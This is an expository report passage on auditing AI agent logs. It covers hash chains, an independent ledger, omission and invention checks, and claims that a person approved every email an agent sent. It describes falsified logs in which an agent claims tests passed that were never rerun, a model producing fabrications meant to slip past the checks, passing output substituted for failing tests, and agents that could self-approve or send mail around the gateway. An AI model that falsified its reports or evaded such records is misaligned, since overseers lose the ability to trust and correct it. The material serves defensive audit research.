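A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 7 of a log contains "three tests failed" and has a hash that begins 4b9e. Entry 8 stores that hash next to its own text, and the hash of entry 8 covers both. If someone later changes entry 7 to "all tests passed", the hash of entry 7 changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 8. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

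*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for approving agents' actions from a separate computer, adds a running number to each entry. The hash of entry *i* is then

h(i) = H(h(i−1), i, x(i)),

where H is the hash function and x(i) is the content of the entry. If someone removes entry 7, the numbers jump from 6 to 8 and the hash stored in entry 8 matches nothing.

Someone with full control of the log could still change entry 7 and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain would be consistent. They could also delete the last twenty entries, leaving a shorter but valid chain. The usual defence is to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, since a single hash is enough to reveal later that the log has changed.

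These methods work well for their purpose. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) built a recorder that hashes each of an agent's actions and regularly publishes a summary hash on a public blockchain. In their tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering of past entries, with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second per action, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions cost $2.30.

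But the recorder protects only the entries it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of its goals, and that new entries may be false once an attacker controls the computer running the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly says that publishing hashes can support the claim that a record existed and has not changed, but not that the record is true. Zhao formally proves that an intact log may be incomplete.

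### A false log with a valid chain

Dai and colleagues demonstrated this limit on aider, a coding tool that logs each of the model's replies in a text file. They wrapped the code that writes the log so that aider would falsify it during the run. Aider left out the model's first reply in 14 runs, and in 14 others it added a closing paragraph that the model had not written, in which the agent claimed to have rerun the whole test suite and seen every test pass.

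The hash chain over the log was valid in all 28 runs. The false paragraph was in the log from the start, so the chain had no later change to detect.

This result follows directly from how hash chains work, so it is more a demonstration than a discovery. It is still useful because, as Zhao notes, signed logs are offered as audit trails for agents. In the terms of paragraph .10, a hash chain is a control over changes to a log after it is written. An auditor would need other evidence that the entries were accurate and complete when the harness wrote them.

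### What readers can establish from a log

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could make up for some of these weaknesses. They ran five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and the smaller mini-swe-agent) twice on each of fourteen software bugs, for up to seven minutes per run. Eight of the bugs recreated failures from real production systems, such as a "dry run" option that made changes it should only have previewed. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bugs in open-source projects. All 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5.

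Three models then read the logs: Claude Sonnet 5 itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each had to list the agent's steps, name the fault the agent was working on and judge whether the agent's change had fixed that fault. Each also had to quote evidence and state whether each quotation was only the agent's word or had other support. The models also received two files that the researchers had made themselves, containing the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes.

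Three other model instances graded the answers about the fault, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them marked it correct. A program counted a quotation as corroborated if the words appeared in the cited file and came from a recorded tool output or one of the researchers' files, not from the agent.

| Reader | Named the right fault | Quotations the reader considered corroborated | Quotations the program found corroborated | Overrating |
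|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 86.7% | 68.8% | 17.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94.0% | 48.4% | 45.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96.2% | 41.1% | 55.1 points |

The logs helped the readers diagnose faults. With only the final code, they named the fault in 17%, 3% and 14% of runs respectively. Claude Sonnet 5 may have had an advantage in reading its own runs, but it also named the fault in 83% of runs driven by DeepSeek and 88% of those driven by GPT-5.5. The rates depend a good deal on the grader, and the strictest one gave the three readers 72%, 59% and 49%.

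The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. In one log, a tool output confirmed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent began its next message by saying that all checks passed. A reader who quotes that message is quoting the agent's claim, not the tool output. Misquotation also explains part of the gap, since 15% of DeepSeek's quotations did not appear in the file it cited.

The program's labels could also be wrong. Five people checked 100 of them and agreed with 82. In ten of the 18 disagreements, the people could not find a quotation that the program had located word for word. In seven of the other eight, they gave less credit than the program did, so the readers may have overrated their evidence by slightly more than the table shows.

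Even a corroborated quotation usually depended on the harness. Only 16% to 22% of quotations came from text that the harness had not written, all of it in the researchers' two files. The share was low partly because the study's design made no other outside material available, but a reviewer of most deployed agents would not have even those files.

The readers' lists of steps were also incomplete. In a typical run, they identified only 33% to 40% of the agent's main actions on the relevant files, though they rarely invented one. These omissions matter more to an auditor who has to establish everything an agent did than to a developer who wants to understand a bug.

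### Can a reader spot an altered log?

For the next test, a script made one change to a copy of each of 115 logs. It deleted an entry in 46 copies, rewrote one in 28 and added a made-up one in 41. The readers saw altered and unaltered copies in separate sessions and decided whether each was genuine. Twenty people did the same task. Three of them judged each copy, and the majority verdict counted.

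| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| People | 36.5% | 9.6% |

All of them did better than chance, but not by enough to rely on. Suppose a company had 1,000 logs and someone had altered ten of them. At these rates, Claude would flag about five of the altered logs and 52 clean ones. Gemini would flag eight or nine of the altered logs, but also 413 clean ones, so its high detection rate would be of little practical use.

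The researchers caused some of Gemini's false alarms. To save space, they had replaced repeated passages in some logs with placeholders, which Gemini seems to have treated as suspicious. They estimate that the placeholders raised its false-alarm rate by about ten percentage points. Without them, the rate would still be above 30%.

The models had particular trouble detecting deleted entries. Claude flagged 66% of the copies with an invented entry but only 39% of those with a deleted one. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the copies with a deletion, barely more than the 20% of clean copies it flagged. A more capable model might be better at detecting invented entries, which can contradict the rest of the log. It would improve less on deletions if nothing left in the log refers to the missing entry.

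The researchers also asked two of the models whether the logs that aider had falsified were faithful. Claude objected to all 14 logs with the invented paragraph, compared with five of 13 honest ones. It detected that the paragraph mentioned a test run whose output was not in the log. It objected to seven of the 14 logs with a missing reply, which is not clearly different from its rate on honest logs. DeepSeek objected to 11 of 14 honest logs, so its objections were almost no use for identifying falsified logs.

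The direct question helped Claude a lot. When the researchers asked only what happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's report in all 14 cases and never treated it as false. A reviewer who uses a model to read logs should therefore ask it separately whether the log supports each statement made in it, though this cannot replace a second record.

### A ledger outside the harness

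A harness can write anything in its own log, but to do the work it has to call the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues put recorders at both points. One logs every request to the model and every reply. The other logs each program that starts, each file that changes and, in later tests, each program's exit code, the number it returns on finishing to show whether it succeeded.

Both recorders write to a database, the ledger, that the harness is not supposed to be able to alter. The ledger is hash-chained, and a public timestamping service records its latest hash. A third small program copies the agent log as the harness writes it, so if the log file is edited later, it will no longer match the copy.

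The ledger is an independent record of the run. Two automatic checks reconcile it with the agent log in both directions, much as the wholesaler's auditor worked from both the invoices and the deliveries. The omission check looks for each ledger item in the log, so it would find the tool calls that SWE-agent dropped. The invention check looks for each log item in the ledger, so it would find aider's false paragraph, which the model never sent.

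An item here is one message from the model, the contents of one tool call, or one tool output. Each harness stores these differently, so each log format needs its own rule for splitting the file into items. Each rule takes between 15 and 26 lines of code. The checks compare text and do not use a model to judge the items.

Giving the ledger to the model readers instead had much less effect. Their success in naming the fault changed by no more than about two points. The share of their quotations that came from text the harness had not written rose by 12 points for Claude and five for each of the others. But much of what they quoted from the ledger was still the agent's own words, and the ledger proves that the model wrote those words but not that they are true.

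### How many alterations the checks found

In the 28 runs where aider falsified its log, the checks found all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions. They flagged none of 28 unfalsified aider logs. This was an easy test because the researchers knew exactly what was false.

The researchers next ran the checks on the 115 altered copies that the readers had seen, and the checks found 98. For this test the software could compare each altered copy with its original and ignore anything that appeared in both, which an auditor with a single log could not do. The omission check also flagged 19 of the 115 clean copies, mostly because the researchers had shortened those copies.

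The more realistic tests used one log at a time.

| Logs tested | Alterations found | Clean logs flagged by the invention check |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek runs on five harnesses, held out while the rules were written | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions; 37 of 115 with those named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed before the first run | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
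| GPT-5.5 runs on cline and opencode, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The two false-alarm figures in the first row are far apart because of exemptions. Some text belongs in a log even though it never passes between the harness and the model. For example, when a run ends, the harness may record the last tool's output without sending it back. The invention check flags this output unless someone has added an exemption. The researchers had expected this for cline but found it in SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent only after reading those logs, and then added exemptions. On the first day, an auditor would probably have faced closer to 37 false alarms than to one.

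The GPT-5.5 runs are the better evidence because the researchers published the rules and exemptions in their code repository before the runs began. The checks raised no false alarms on 84 logs, but this might only be because the rules were too lenient, so the researchers also compared each log with the ledger of a different run. The checks then flagged every log, so leniency is an unlikely explanation.

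The last column covers only the invention check. The omission check also flagged some clean logs, including those from 15 of the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. In all 15, SWE-agent had dropped tool calls, so the researchers rightly do not count these findings as false alarms. On six of cline's 28 logs, the check flagged long file contents that cline had stored in shortened form. These are real differences between log and ledger, but an auditor would have to look into each one before dismissing it.

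The figure of 52 out of 56 also depends on a correction to the scoring. Opencode keeps its log in a database, and the scoring program chosen in advance could not read the exported text properly, so it found only three of eight omissions. When the researchers decoded the export correctly, the same check found all eight. The correction seems reasonable, but they made it after they had seen the result.

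### Where a forger could still succeed

The two alterations that the checks missed in the main GPT-5.5 test were an omission and a rewrite. The rewrite changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the final tool output of a run. The checks exempted that output because it never went back to the model. This exemption matters because the last test result is often the line a reviewer cares about most. The test program's exit code would normally expose the change, so in a deployment it would make sense to compare the exit code with the reported result routinely.

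To find other gaps, Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries and asked it to add one fabrication to each of 100 logs without being caught. The check caught all 65 attempts in which DeepSeek wrote something new. It missed the other 35, in which DeepSeek repeated a sentence the model had written elsewhere in the run, because the check tested only whether the sentence was in the ledger.

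Repeating a true report can do harm. An agent might truthfully report that all tests pass, then make another change that breaks something. If someone copied the earlier report to the end of the log, the final version would look tested.

A stricter version of the check allows each ledger entry to support only one log entry. It was repaired after the first 50 attempts and then caught all of the next 50, including the repeated sentences, even though DeepSeek knew about the repair. But it also flagged two of 21 clean cline logs, while the original check flagged none of them.

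Finally, the researchers built a harness that misled both the model and anyone reading the log. In 14 runs of mini-swe-agent, a small program was set to replace a failing test's output with passing output before it reached the model or the log. The test failed and its output was replaced in 11 of those runs. The record of model traffic did not reveal the replacements because it contained the same false output as the log. Checking the exit codes identified all 11 and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

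In 12 of the 14 runs the agent fixed the bug anyway, so only two ended with a false result. In those two, Claude correctly judged from the log alone that the bug remained, but judged it fixed when it also had the ledger. The false output appeared in both records, and Claude apparently took their agreement as confirmation. An auditor who took the reinsurers' records as proof that Equity Funding's customers existed would have made the same mistake.

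### Costs and blind spots

The ledger adds little overhead. It needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, though the researchers' implementation used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the ledger kept every version. Routing a model call through the recorder added about one millisecond. The code is about 230 lines long, excluding the rules for reading each log format. Maintenance would probably be the larger burden, since a harness developer who changes the log format may break the rule for reading it.

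Some events never reach either recorder. Nothing outside the harness records the prompts it writes, so the invention check skips them, and a forger could put false text in them. The recorder on the computer logs that a test program ran and whether it succeeded, but not what it printed. If a tool runs on somebody else's server, the ledger can contain only the messages sent to and from it, so a reviewer checking a payment still needs the bank's statement.

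The protection also depends on the harness being unable to bypass the recorders. Nothing enforced this in the first 140 runs. Both recorders used the same database account, the harness had access to its login details, and the harness could in principle have contacted the model directly. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers separated the accounts and blocked every network connection except the one through the recorder. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 main runs. An auditor who wanted to rely on a ledger would have to test settings like these before considering whether the ledger and log match.

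These results also come from short programming tasks run by one research team. The harnesses that wrote false logs did so because the researchers had altered them, and the study offers no evidence that any developer has deliberately designed a harness to do this. A ledger is probably more immediately useful for finding ordinary defects like SWE-agent's.

### Who keeps the ledger?

In the study, the operator ran both the agents and the ledger, and the checks assume the operator is honest. A company that wanted to hide what its agent had done could alter both the ledger and the log. In a financial audit, a ledger kept by the company would need testing under paragraph .10, like the log of the company's own mail gateway, though the ledger would still be better evidence than the agent log alone.

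The model provider can give a partial answer, because it may keep its own copies of the calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 main GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, and all 426 matched.

This comes close to asking the bank directly. An auditor using this method would want to get the copies from the provider rather than through the company, and would have to ask soon, since the researchers retrieved theirs within 24 hours. The provider's copies also cover only what the model received and wrote, so an auditor could not tell from them whether a company had deleted the ledger's entries about programs and files.

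### Numbered entries at points an agent cannot avoid

The ledger exposes an omission only when someone compares it with another record. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reveal some omissions from a single record. It identifies five actions that agents in a group must take to have any effect: call a model, call a tool, send a message to another agent, write to shared memory, or delegate a task. A recording program that the agents cannot influence would write an entry for each action, number the entries in sequence and add them to a hash chain. It would regularly publish its latest hashes in a public log.

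If entries are numbered in sequence and the recorder for tool calls has entries 41, 42 and 44, entry 43 is missing. Auditors use numbered delivery notes for the same purpose. An investigator can't tell from the gap what the missing entry contained, but knows which entry to ask about, and software could raise an alarm as soon as entry 44 arrives.

Sequence numbers help only if something outside the harness assigns them before anyone can drop an entry. If SWE-agent had numbered only the calls it accepted, its logs would have shown no gap where the 35 refused calls were missing. A dishonest recorder could hide events in the same way, by numbering only those it meant to keep. Sardianos and colleagues accept that a dishonest recorder cannot be defeated within one organisation. They propose that separate organisations keep their own records, so that a false entry in one conflicts with the others.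 They would require such independent support before an investigation named anyone as responsible.

Actions that bypass all five points would leave no gap either. The proposal therefore has the operator publish, before the agents start work, a signed list of the channels it records and the known channels it does not. An auditor could use this list even without the rest of the design, to distinguish evidence that nobody collected from evidence that has gone missing.

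Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as an architecture, not a system. They have not tested it experimentally, so there are no detection or false-alarm rates to compare with the ledger's. They also leave open whether it would take too many resources to run on a busy system.

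## Case 6: the claim that a person approved every email an agent sent

Case 5 compared the log of one run with a ledger of that run. Customers and auditors more often want to know whether an agent followed a rule every time over a longer period. Zhao works through one such claim, "a person approves every external email", in a teaching example with an invented firm, emails and records.

The firm's agent summarizes the documents in one folder and emails documents to people, some of them outside the firm. The claim that a person approved every email is too vague to check. It doesn't specify what period it covers, whether clicking "OK" in a chat window counts as approval, or whether one approval can cover ten documents. Two careful auditors could therefore read the same records and reach opposite conclusions.

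### Making the claim testable

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it names no policy. The idea comes from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts, which requires a practitioner to ask whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence will be available before accepting the work.

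The firm and the auditor have to agree on all this before they look at the evidence. Otherwise the firm could read its logs first and then choose a definition of approval that the logs satisfy.

| Element | In the email case |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant that names its recipient and attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
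| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from March 1 to March 31, 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent log, from the agent's side; the grant log, from the authorization server; the delivery log, from the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts defined below |

A grant is a permission issued by the authorization server, a separate system that controls what the agent may do. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which computes a hash of each attachment. An auditor can compare this hash with the one in the grant to check whether the agent sent the file the person approved.

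The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient. A customer who heard "a person approves every external email" would probably assume more. Finding this difference may be the most useful result of the exercise, since the firm now has to either publish the narrower claim or collect evidence for the broader one.

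The firm's identity team exports the grant log, and its IT department exports the delivery log. Both logs are independent of the agent and the team that runs it, but not of the firm.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

The claim is contradicted if the auditor can establish from the records that at least one email in scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing item, such as a grant, the record that should contain it has to be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

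Zhao takes the claim through five states of evidence, labelled A to E.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but it contains no emails, so the claim about March is undecidable.

State B adds the logs for one email, tx-19, and all three logs agree. At 10:02:11 on March 4, a user named Alvarez approved a grant for the email's recipient and attachment. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and hash. The email complied with P-7, but the claim covers the whole month and is undecidable until the auditor has matched every other delivery to a grant.

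In State C, the agent sent email tx-23, with an attachment, to an outside press address on March 6. The agent log contains a confirmation from the agent's chat window under Alvarez's account, but the confirmation does not identify a grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the grant log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant covering it. These records contradict the March claim. Alvarez may well have wanted to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant.

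State D concerns email tx-31. The agent log lists no grant for the email and lacks the reference number that would link it to entries in other logs. A storage migration destroyed the grant log for that hour. No surviving record shows a grant, but one may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable, and Zhao warns that reporting a violation would be an error. *Auditable Agents*, the earlier framework Zhao builds on, makes the general point that logging more events will not help if the records lack a field the policy depends on.

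If an undecidable verdict has no consequences in State D, a firm with something to hide is better off losing its logs. Zhao suggests reporting the lost log as a separate finding and leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. It seems fairest for the firm to bear it, since it made the claim and was responsible for keeping the records. A customer can treat "undecidable" as "not shown" without accusing anyone of a violation.

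In State E, the signed, hash-chained agent log passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. No grant matches the fourth. People also use that account, and if one of them sent the email, the claim doesn't cover it. The agent may instead have sent it outside its logged path, or the log may have dropped the entry. In either of those cases, the email would be another violation. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identification of the program that sent it, shows whether the agent was the sender.

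### Why a log without violations is not enough

Suppose the agent log lists two emails, a and b, and both have valid grants. The log would be identical whether the agent sent only these two emails that month or also sent email c without a grant and left it out.

Zhao calls a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. It may return "undecidable" as often as necessary. A rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both histories, because the log is the same in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with email c, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one without it, so such a rule must return "undecidable" to be sound.

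Let R(w) be the records in history w, and let f be the rule. If R(w₁) = R(w₂), then f(R(w₁)) = f(R(w₂)). If the claim is also true in w₁ and false in w₂, any verdict other than "undecidable" is wrong in one of them.

Suppose the agent could always have sent an unapproved email without changing any record the rule uses. Then any set of records is consistent with a history in which the claim is false, because even if every recorded email was approved, the agent could have sent another that left no trace in those records. Returning "supported" would be wrong in that history, so no sound rule can return "supported" from such records.

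Using a more capable model to read the log would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on how carefully anyone reads it. The gateway's log would help, because email c would appear in it and the two histories would no longer look the same.

### Why one exception can refute the claim

"Contradicted" is much easier to establish. The records show that the agent sent tx-23 and that no grant covered it. Under Zhao's assumptions, both facts hold in every history that fits those records, so the claim is false in all of them, however many other emails complied.

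To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every email. If the gateway listed 212 deliveries in March, the auditor would have to find 212 grants, and would also need a reason to believe that no email bypassed the gateway. If the record for one email were lost, the auditor could not return "supported", even after finding the other 211 grants.

The claim would be contradicted whether 1 or 200 of a firm's 212 emails were unapproved, so a customer would want the number as well as the verdict to see how bad the problem is.

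### Coverage, approval and completeness

Zhao derives three conditions from the argument about identical records. Zhao acknowledges that auditors already apply similar tests to company accounts, but the conditions are harder to meet for agents because the agent's side often writes the only record of both the action and the approval.

**Coverage.** The evidence has to rule out violations that are missing from the agent log. An independent record can do this if it is kept at a point that every relevant action must pass through, such as the mail gateway. Comparing that record with the agent log in both directions tests both occurrence and completeness, as the ledger checks did in Case 5.

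The arguments of a tool call are the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient and attachment. Suppose the grant log shows that Alvarez approved "send email" but doesn't record the recipient. Alvarez may have approved sending a file to the firm's lawyer. The grant log would be the same whether the agent sent the file to the lawyer or to a journalist, so it cannot show that a person approved the email the agent actually sent. If the agent's side wrote the only record of the approval, it is also possible that nobody approved anything.

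The approval must also have been valid when the agent sent the email. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) separately argues that a record can't settle a question if the answer depends on something the record omits. One of Janssen's examples is whether an agent's authority was valid when the agent used it. If Alvarez approved an email at 10:00, withdrew the approval at 10:05 and the agent sent it at 10:10, an auditor whose log included approvals but not withdrawals would see only the approval and couldn't tell whether it was still valid at 10:10.

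Like the hash chains in Case 5, signatures can protect a log's integrity without showing that the log is complete. If the agent's side never submits an entry for email c, the signed log still verifies and still matches any copy of its latest hash that an outsider holds. In State E, the log verified but was missing one email.

### What a recorded approval is worth

Many agents ask for approval in their own interface, as in State C. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Under the draft, the agent has to tie each confirmation to a grant from the authorization server. The draft was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. A working group of the task force has adopted it and replaced it with its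 own version, which is still a work in progress.

The draft also lists the minimum fields for an audit record, which include the action the agent requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A firm could therefore log every field on the list and still lack one that P-7 depends on. IDPro's *Assembly Required* says that the existing protocol for asking a user to approve something doesn't work well for approvals in the middle of a task, and that work on a new draft has begun.

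Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that a log entry such as "Alice approved" does not show which file, policy version or sequence of steps her approval covered. In their design, a separate program, not the agent, holds the password or key needed for the action. It acts only if a stored approval matches the exact file, the policy version and the path the workflow took, so any change to the file after approval blocks the action. Zhao similarly recommends that the firm's gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email. That seems better than relying on an audit, because an auditor would find tx-23 only after the press had received it.

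The evidence for the guarded-commit design is still limited. The researchers reconstructed its records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, but did not compare the design with an approval system in use. The design also fails if the agent can get the key. The researchers note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands in a setting where the user's credentials are accessible.

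An agent's account of its permissions can be wrong even if nobody intends to deceive. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested seven models that maintained an agent's memory of who had permitted what. In one example, a manager allowed a buyer to spend up to $6,000 with a caterer on lunches and coffee, and later limited this to lunches. A purchasing record then listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record had no authority to change the permission, but the model added refreshments to the memory. An agent relying on that memory would order refreshments as if they were authorized.

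When the models updated a structured memory step by step, they created a false permission for up to 45.4% of the unauthorized requests. Agents given a memory with a false permission acted on it in 99% of trials. The tests covered working memory, not audit logs, but an agent that logs its permissions from such a memory would log permissions that nobody gave. This is a good reason to take approvals from the authorization server.

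### Did the person read it?

Even a perfect grant shows only that someone approved the email from a signed-in account. Zhao says the audit cannot establish what Alvarez understood or intended, or who is legally responsible. Auditors have the same difficulty with managers' reviews. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" about whether a review was effective. Auditors typically look for evidence of what the reviewer investigated and concluded.

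Data suggest that people who supervise agents often approve actions without properly reviewing them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding tool. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the rate alone does not show carelessness. In a more informative controlled test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

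Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Still, a log of this test would have accurately recorded 910 human approvals of dangerous commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

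*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes prompts that show the tool, file and recipient as a monitor recorded them, not as the agent describes them. If any of these change after the review, the system should check again. The prompt should also repeat the user's original restriction and describe the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. P-7 would miss combined effects because it evaluates each email separately. Alvarez could approve three emails that each contain a harmless part of a document and together reveal all of it.

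Zhao argues that having a person approve every action separately, as some people would prefer, may encourage people to trust the system without thinking, and that one grant for a defined batch is just as easy to check. The tester data support the first point, since attention fell as prompts accumulated. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to read them. A batch grant has its own risk, because one careless click approves everything in the batch.

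### What if the agent invents actions?

Zhao's proofs assume that the agent's side may omit actions but never records one it did not take. The second part of this assumption seems optimistic, because in Case 5 altered software added a false test run to the log.

The impossibility results still hold if the log can contain invented entries. Allowing those entries only adds possible histories, so the two histories with identical logs are still possible, and a sound rule still can't return "supported".

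The refutation in State C is less secure. The gateway shows that someone sent tx-23 from the agent's account, but people use that account too, and only the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. If the log could contain invented actions, a person might have sent tx-23, and the March claim could be true. An agent has little reason to invent its own violation, so most auditors would accept the entry, much as they would believe a finance director who admits that a list is wrong. Recording the sending program at the gateway, which Zhao recommends because of State E, would also remove this doubt.

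Invented log entries matter more for claims that an agent did something required. If a firm claimed that its agent answered every complaint, one invented reply in the log could hide a failure. The auditor would have to trace each logged reply to a delivery at the gateway.

The assumption also covers only actions. The proofs allow the agent's side to record an approval that nobody gave, so the false permissions that Cerruti and colleagues found are consistent with Zhao's model.

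### What if the independent records are wrong?

Zhao treats the authorization server and the gateway as accurate and assumes that the agent's side cannot alter or forge their records. Zhao also assumes that an approval under Alvarez's account came from Alvarez. But an agent that can use Alvarez's signed-in browser might be able to approve its own request, and the grant log would look the same as if Alvarez had approved it.

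An auditor can't tell from a record's format whether the record is true. In *Record Sufficiency*, which relies on Zhao's result, Brandes (2026) made 164 copies of three invented decision records, each copy with one defect. A format check rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. Brandes notes that a false record would pass every such check. An auditor would have to test the controls over the gateway and the authorization server, including who can change their logs and who can sign in as Alvarez.

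The firm also owns all three systems. A dishonest firm could delete tx-23 from each of them, just as the operator in Case 5 could alter both its log and its ledger. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who labels a record "verified" state who checked it and how separate the checker was from the agent. Where full independence is impossible, the label should come with the assumptions that the checker and the agent share. In the email case, the auditor would have to disclose that the verdict depends on the honesty of the firm's IT department.

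The method has a deeper problem if the independent records can contain even rare errors. If the gateway might miss one email in a million, the same records could also come from a history with one unrecorded violation. By the argument above, no sound rule could then return "supported", because soundness requires certainty and no real record provides it.

Financial auditors aim for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. By that standard, an agent log can provide some evidence even without a second record. Suppose a harness drops one email in ten at random. If the agent sent one unapproved email, the log would omit it only 10% of the time, so a log without violations is ten times as likely if there was no violation as if there was one. But if a fault makes the harness drop exactly those emails that have no grant, the log will show no violations whether or not any occurred, so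 it provides no evidence that every email was approved. An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the harness has this fault or drops emails at random.

Zhao's result is therefore best read as a warning about what a log cannot rule out. It doesn't show that the log is worthless or establish how much assurance a reasonably reliable log provides.

### Necessary, but not sufficient

Even when the three conditions are met, the claim may be false, or an auditor may be unable to support it. The gateway helps only if every email must pass through it. If the agent can open a private webmail account in a browser, it can send a document that none of the three logs contains.

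*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a log as complete by construction if no action of the relevant kind can take effect before the system has committed an entry for it. Instructing an agent to log its own actions would not meet this standard, because a bug could let the agent act without logging the action. To meet it for email, the firm would have to block every route out of its network except the gateway and have the gateway commit an entry before releasing each message.

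An outsider would still have to trust that the gateway worked this way. *Agent Flight Recorder*, which describes the blockchain-backed recorder in Case 5, suggests using special hardware that can prove which program a gateway ran. An auditor could compare that proof with a published version of the program. This would make it harder to bypass the record, but someone could still steal the hardware's key or find a route outside the protected area.

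The method also suits some policies better than others. P-7 is easy to check because it depends on recipients, hashes and times. To check a rule that the agent must not disclose identifying information, someone would have to read the attachments and judge whether they contain any, and Zhao does not make that possible.

Zhao borrows the structure of an assurance engagement but leaves out materiality, sampling and auditor independence. Materiality is the size at which an error would matter to the people who use the result. Without it, a single unapproved email refutes the March claim, whether the email contains a lunch menu or a contract. Without sampling, which Case 8 covers, an auditor has to check every email. A verdict would deserve less trust if the auditor had also built the firm's approval system, even if the decision rule were sound.

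Zhao acknowledges that nobody has tested the method on real or simulated records. In the proposed test, testers would plant known violations in complete records, then delete fields or whole logs, or trim the agent log and sign it again. They would score auditors using the method on correct verdicts, correct uses of "undecidable", false accusations and the time each check took. The proofs do not depend on such a test, but it would show whether an auditor can tell State C from State D in long records with unlabelled gaps.

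## Case 7: controls over agent logs in financial reporting and under the EU AI Act

Before relying on the mail gateway in Case 6, an auditor would need to know who can change its records and whether an email can bypass it. These are questions about controls, and paragraph .10 of AS 1105 allows an auditor to test the controls over information instead of the information itself. This option is attractive for agent logs because one agent can make thousands of tool calls a month, many of which leave no outside record.

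Suppose a company uses an agent to reconcile its bank accounts. Each month the agent compares the bank's list of payments with the company's ledger, looks into the differences and writes a summary. The financial controller reads the summary, investigates the differences it lists and signs off. The auditor wants to use the agent log as evidence of what the agent checked, and the controller's review as evidence that the company catches errors in its cash records.

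### Testing whether the harness logs everything

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on auditing a company's internal controls, distinguishes deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. A control has a deficiency in design if it would miss its objective even when working as intended, and a deficiency in operation if its design is sound but it doesn't work that way in practice. SWE-agent's logs in Case 5 had a deficiency in design, because the harness left refused calls out of the log even when everything was running normally. A log that stops because the disk is full has a deficiency in operation.

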